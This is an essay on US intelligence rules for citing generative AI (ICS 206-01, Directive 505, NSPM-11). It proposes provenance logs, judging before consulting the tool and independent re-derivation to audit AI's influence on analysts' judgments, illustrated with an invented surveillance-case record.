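US intelligence agencies have a rule on citing generative AI. Federal News Network reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) signed Intelligence Community Standard 206-01 on 2 December 2024, replacing a 2017 version that was not public. The standard adds detail to Directive 206, the agencies' general rule on sourcing. That directive, published as ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements*, requires every distributed version of a covered report to contain sourcing information, with limited exceptions.

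Standard 206-01 governs how analysts cite public information, commercial information, and the open-source intelligence they derive entirely from those two. According to MeriTalk, it covers all-source reports (which combine several kinds of intelligence) and stand-alone open-source products. Pangea Research says that a daily media summary needs less description of its sources than a full assessment, and that internal research databases don't need formal citations.

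A citation for generative AI should identify the tool and the analyst's prompt. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post for a software vendor, reproduces what she presents as the standard's example. It names an imaginary platform, TalkXYZ, and quotes the whole prompt, which requests a formal report on the history of Beijing with citations from National Geographic. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a practitioner's checklist, also tells analysts to record the model version, relevant settings, performance figures and origin of the training data. Pangea Research notes that if a source changes rapidly and helped shape a report's conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. This rule seems to cover a chatbot's answer, because the same prompt may produce a different answer the next day.

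The standard works well for the Beijing example, where the tool is a source of information, but badly for the surveillance case. The surveillance team's report is neither public nor commercial, so the standard may not apply when an analyst asks a tool to interpret it. Even if she cites the tool anyway, readers can't tell from a prompt such as "What does this report mean?" what the tool answered or whether she agreed.

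Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies more broadly. Intelligence personnel remain accountable under it for analysis that draws on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject a tool's findings. Agencies must also tell recipients, "such as through a watermark", when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. The directive doesn't define substantial influence, which neither the analyst nor her supervisor can observe directly. "Data" also may not include a judgment in a finished report. Most of the directive, including the duty to tell recipients, doesn't apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

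The rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, rescinded an earlier memorandum that Directive 505 had relied on for its risk rules. It ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems by 3 September. If officials have issued that policy, they don't appear to have published it. NSPM-11 contains no rule on how analysts should mark or log their use of AI. ODNI is also preparing a policy blueprint and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology*.

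Debora Pfaff thinks that current rules can't answer questions such as how to audit AI's influence, and she makes five recommendations. Agencies should:

- require reports to separate AI's contributions from people's and to describe the prompts
- protect dissent, devil's advocacy and other methods that keep human thinking central
- use several models alongside human judgment, so that analysts don't all converge on one answer
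- train analysts in the limitations of AI
- keep audit logs and review cases in which AI-derived judgments led to mistakes

Her requirement to separate contributions goes further than Standard 206-01 because it would apply to reasoning as well as sources. But it depends on analysts being able to tell which contributions were their own, and the memory experiments give good reason to doubt that they can. Her audit logs would help establish who contributed what.

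Analysts may also fear, with some reason, that disclosure will reduce their readers' trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for a task. But concealment is risky, because people lost even more trust when someone else revealed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves.

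A vague label may lead readers to assume that AI did more of the work than it did. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested labels on news headlines with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy whether the headline was true or false, largely because they assumed that AI had written it without supervision. An intelligence customer might make the same assumption on reading "AI was used in this report". A note that the tool translated two intercepts, or that it proposed one of the explanations, leaves him less to guess. He may still trust the judgment less, which may be justified if the tool supplied the conclusion.

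Analysts can disclose only the AI contributions they know about. Defense One reported that the CIA's planned AI "coworkers" will be built into the platforms analysts already use, and an analyst may not notice that a search page has summarised or reordered her results. Labels could solve part of this if software attached them to each summary as it was written and kept them attached when somebody copied the text. Directive 505 has a related requirement that agencies keep data traceable between AI inputs and outputs as far as practicable. But when a search system ranks the report of a sudden illness on page nine, there is no sentence to label. A reviewer could later learn why the analyst never considered illness only from a log of what the system displayed and in what order.

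### Provenance records

A provenance record stores the analyst's requests, the tool's answers and what the analyst did with them. Such a record is technically easy to collect. For *CoAuthor* (2022), Mina Lee, Percy Liang and Qian Yang recorded 63 writers working with GPT-3 over 1,445 sessions, in enough detail to replay each keystroke and see which suggestions a writer accepted.

Other researchers have built such records into the writing software. Hoque and colleagues' HaLLMark tool, described in *The HaLLMark Effect* (2024), stores a writer's exchanges with a language model and displays them beside the draft, linked to the passages they affected. Thirteen creative writers who tried it said it helped them keep a sense of control and ownership. That is encouraging, but a writer can feel ownership of a text and still be wrong about where its ideas came from. An experiment for analysts would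 have to test whether such a display helps them identify the source of each judgment more accurately, and whether it helps a reviewer find judgments borrowed from the model.

Marking text also misses ideas that people take from a chatbot and put into their own words, which is when their memories are least reliable. If the tool writes "checking for surveillance" and the analyst types "looking for a tail", software that tracks pasted text will credit her with the sentence. The log still contains the suggestion, with an earlier timestamp, but somebody has to notice that the two phrases mean the same thing. A language model could search for such matches, but a match wouldn't prove that she took the idea from the tool, because she may have had it before she opened the chat.

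A log can reveal omissions. Daniel Suitor, a former government targeting analyst who now works for an AI vendor, points out in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* that an analyst who pastes the body of a report into a tool may leave out context the tool needed. Her reviewer won't know what she left out, but could find out by comparing the log with the original report. The comparison could show, for example, that she pasted the three observations without the team's warning that they had lost sight of the car for ten minutes.

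For government employees, whether to keep AI chats depends partly on records law. The National Archives issued guidance on this in August 2026. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports that the guidance describes when agencies should preserve AI-related material and notes that no single approach suits every case. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) warns that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decisions from oversight. *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), which appears to be a US Army memorandum, is stricter and tells the owners of AI systems to capture prompts and AI-generated content as potential records first, then determine which qualify.

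If a log captures everything, no supervisor will read all of it for an ordinary report. Suppose an analyst makes 40 requests a day for ten working days and the answers average 400 words. The log would contain 160,000 words of answers, and a reviewer who reads 250 words a minute would need more than ten and a half hours to read them.

Checking a sample is quicker but less dependable. If 5 of a report's 60 claims contain unmarked AI suggestions and the reviewer traces 10 claims chosen at random, she has about a 61 per cent chance of finding at least one. She will usually do better by searching the log for each key judgment, any loaded word such as "evasively", and any term of likelihood. Nobody will then read most of the log unless a judgment turns out to be wrong and somebody needs to find out why.

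### Judging first

An analyst can write down her estimate and reasons before she opens the tool. This record shows which ideas she already had and provides the initial estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's suggestion may also change the judgment. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people a nutrition task, choosing a substitute for an ingredient in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these obstacles made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, and the obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought.

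In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for abnormalities in X-rays. The radiologists saw AI advice either from the start or only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They also found it less useful and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They didn't take longer overall.

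Judging first has a drawback even when it takes no extra time. A person who has committed herself to an answer tends to defend it, which makes her less likely to accept the tool's suggestions, whether they are good or bad. If the tool is usually right about a certain kind of question, judging first could lower accuracy. Assessing a spy's behaviour also takes much longer than reading an X-ray, and an analyst who has to set out her reasons and alternatives will probably notice the extra work.

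An analyst in a hurry might type "possibly hostile" just to open the chat window, which would record nothing useful. The entry is harder to fake if it must include a probability, the main reason for it and at least one alternative, and if the agency requires it only for the few judgments that matter most to the customer. Even a careful entry may reflect the tool's influence if the analyst read an AI summary before she read the surveillance report and made her estimate.

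### Independent re-derivation

A second analyst can work from the same file without using the tool or seeing the first analyst's draft. The FBI's mistake in investigating the 2004 Madrid train bombings shows why the draft has to stay hidden. An examiner matched a fingerprint on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Colleagues who knew his conclusion confirmed it, and the FBI arrested Mayfield. The Spanish police then identified the print as an Algerian man's.

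In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. It was actually a pair that the expert had declared a match in casework years earlier. Four of the five now changed their answer. An analyst who knows that a colleague, or the agency's tool, thinks the man was checking for surveillance may be just as open to influence.

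If the second analyst reaches the same conclusion from the file alone, the customer has something close to a separate opinion, and it matters much less who or what produced the original conclusion. The method can also test a conclusion that no analyst reached. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products already go to senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement".

Disagreement is harder to interpret, because analysts also differ when no AI is involved. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and the teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card to almost three times the odds.

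An agency would therefore need to know how often two unaided analysts agree. Suppose, with invented figures, that both analysts choose the same term of likelihood in 60 of 100 unaided pairs, but in only 45 of 100 pairs where one analyst used the tool. If the tool made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. The comparison would be reasonable evidence that the tool changes judgments on average, but it couldn't show that the tool had changed any particular judgment or made it worse.

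Re-deriving a judgment roughly doubles the analysts' work, so agencies could do it only for important judgments and occasional random checks. It also requires a search system with its AI features switched off and analysts who can still work well without them.

### A finished record for the surveillance case

The following record, with invented details, combines all four methods. The analyst reads the original surveillance report before she opens the tool.

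| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:10 | Information | The driver ran red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. |
| 09:25 | First estimate | Checking for surveillance: 30 per cent. One odd drive fits drink or bad navigation just as well. Assumes that the suspect was driving. |
| 09:40 | Request to the tool | Full report attached. Asks for possible explanations, a probability for each and evidence that would separate them. Does not mention the analyst's estimate. |
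| 09:41 | Suggestions | He "drove evasively". Checking for surveillance, 80 per cent. Possible sudden illness. Possible meeting with a foreign officer. Compare his earlier trips. |
| 09:55 | Rejected | "Evasively", because the team reported no motive. The 80 per cent, because the tool gave no figure for how often people drive like this for other reasons. The meeting, because nothing in the file supports it. |
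| 09:55 | Accepted | Illness, as an alternative to test. The comparison with earlier trips, which the analyst had not planned. |
| 10:00 | Second estimate | 35 per cent. |
| Wed 14:00 | New information | Over three months he drove like this only on Thursdays, before visiting the same park. A member of the team saw his face at the wheel. |
| 15:30 | Final judgment | "The subject was probably checking for surveillance." 70 per cent. Rests on the Thursday pattern, which illness, drink and bad navigation explain poorly. Would fall if the travel records proved wrong. |
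| Thu 11:00 | Re-derivation | A colleague without the tool or the draft, working from the surveillance report and travel records, put it at 65 per cent. |
| 12:00 | Endorsement | The analyst signs. |

The analyst wrote down her explanation 15 minutes before she consulted the tool, so the explanation was her own. The tool suggested the illness hypothesis and checking earlier trips. The report did not include the word "evasively".

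The second estimate lets a reviewer separate the influence of the tool's number from that of its advice on where to look. Straight after reading the suggestions, the analyst moved only from 30 to 35 per cent, a weight of advice of (35 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 0.1, so the tool's number barely affected her. The rest of the change came after she saw the travel records, and the tool's advice on where to look may have contributed a great deal to it. A reviewer who compared only the first and final estimates would calculate a weight of (70 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 0.8, and might conclude that she had largely adopted the tool's view.

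How much the tool contributed remains uncertain. She noted that she had not planned to check earlier trips, but she might have thought of it on Tuesday. The colleague's 65 per cent confirms that the evidence supports "probably". It doesn't show how much the tool contributed, because he worked from a file that already contained the records the tool had led her to request. To find out whether an analyst without the tool would have reached the same judgment, the agency would have to give someone Monday's file and let them decide what to ask for.

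The customer doesn't need the table, since two sentences in the report's note on methods would give him most of the information he can use: "The analyst formed this hypothesis before consulting an AI tool. The tool suggested comparing the subject's earlier trips, and that comparison became the main evidence."

### Making the record the product

Agencies usually treat notes like these as temporary working material and distribute only the report. Suitor would keep the notes with the report. He thinks a single record should stay attached to the work each time it changes hands. It would include the customer's original question, the context of the sources, the evidence for and against along with the assumptions, the history of the judgment, and what AI proposed and whether the analyst accepted or rejected it. The idea may be a good one, but Suitor has a commercial interest in it because his employer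 sells software to intelligence agencies.

A more radical version would make the whole reasoning record the official product, with the finished report as one summary of it. Other customers could get longer or shorter summaries. This would help most with layering. An analyst who found "the subject was probably checking for surveillance" in a colleague's work could open the entry, see that it was based on the Thursday pattern, and avoid counting the same records as new support. If the travel records turned out to describe another car, software could alert everyone whose judgments depended on them.

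The record would also be more sensitive than the report. It could expose sources that an agency now removes before distributing an assessment widely, and every customer who received it would need clearance for its most secret item. Analysts who know that their rejected ideas and changes of mind will circulate might think in private and enter a tidy version for the auditors afterwards. The record would then be no better as evidence than the analysts' memories.

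Time pressure would have the same effect. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* already warns that analytic tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". Something similar may have happened with surgical checklists. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to use one. They reported doing so in nearly all operations, but Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that deaths had fallen only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could have been chance. One plausible explanation is that staff who had not chosen the checklist ticked its boxes without having the conversations they were meant to record.

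An agency can have software record whatever it can, such as the times, requests and answers, so that the analyst writes only the entries that require her judgment: her first estimate, what she accepted or rejected, and why. This might take ten minutes for a key judgment, but at that rate all 60 claims in a long report would take ten hours. She also has to believe that an honest entry won't count against her. If managers mark down her performance for entries that say "accepted from the tool", she will soon start recording the tool's suggestions as her own.
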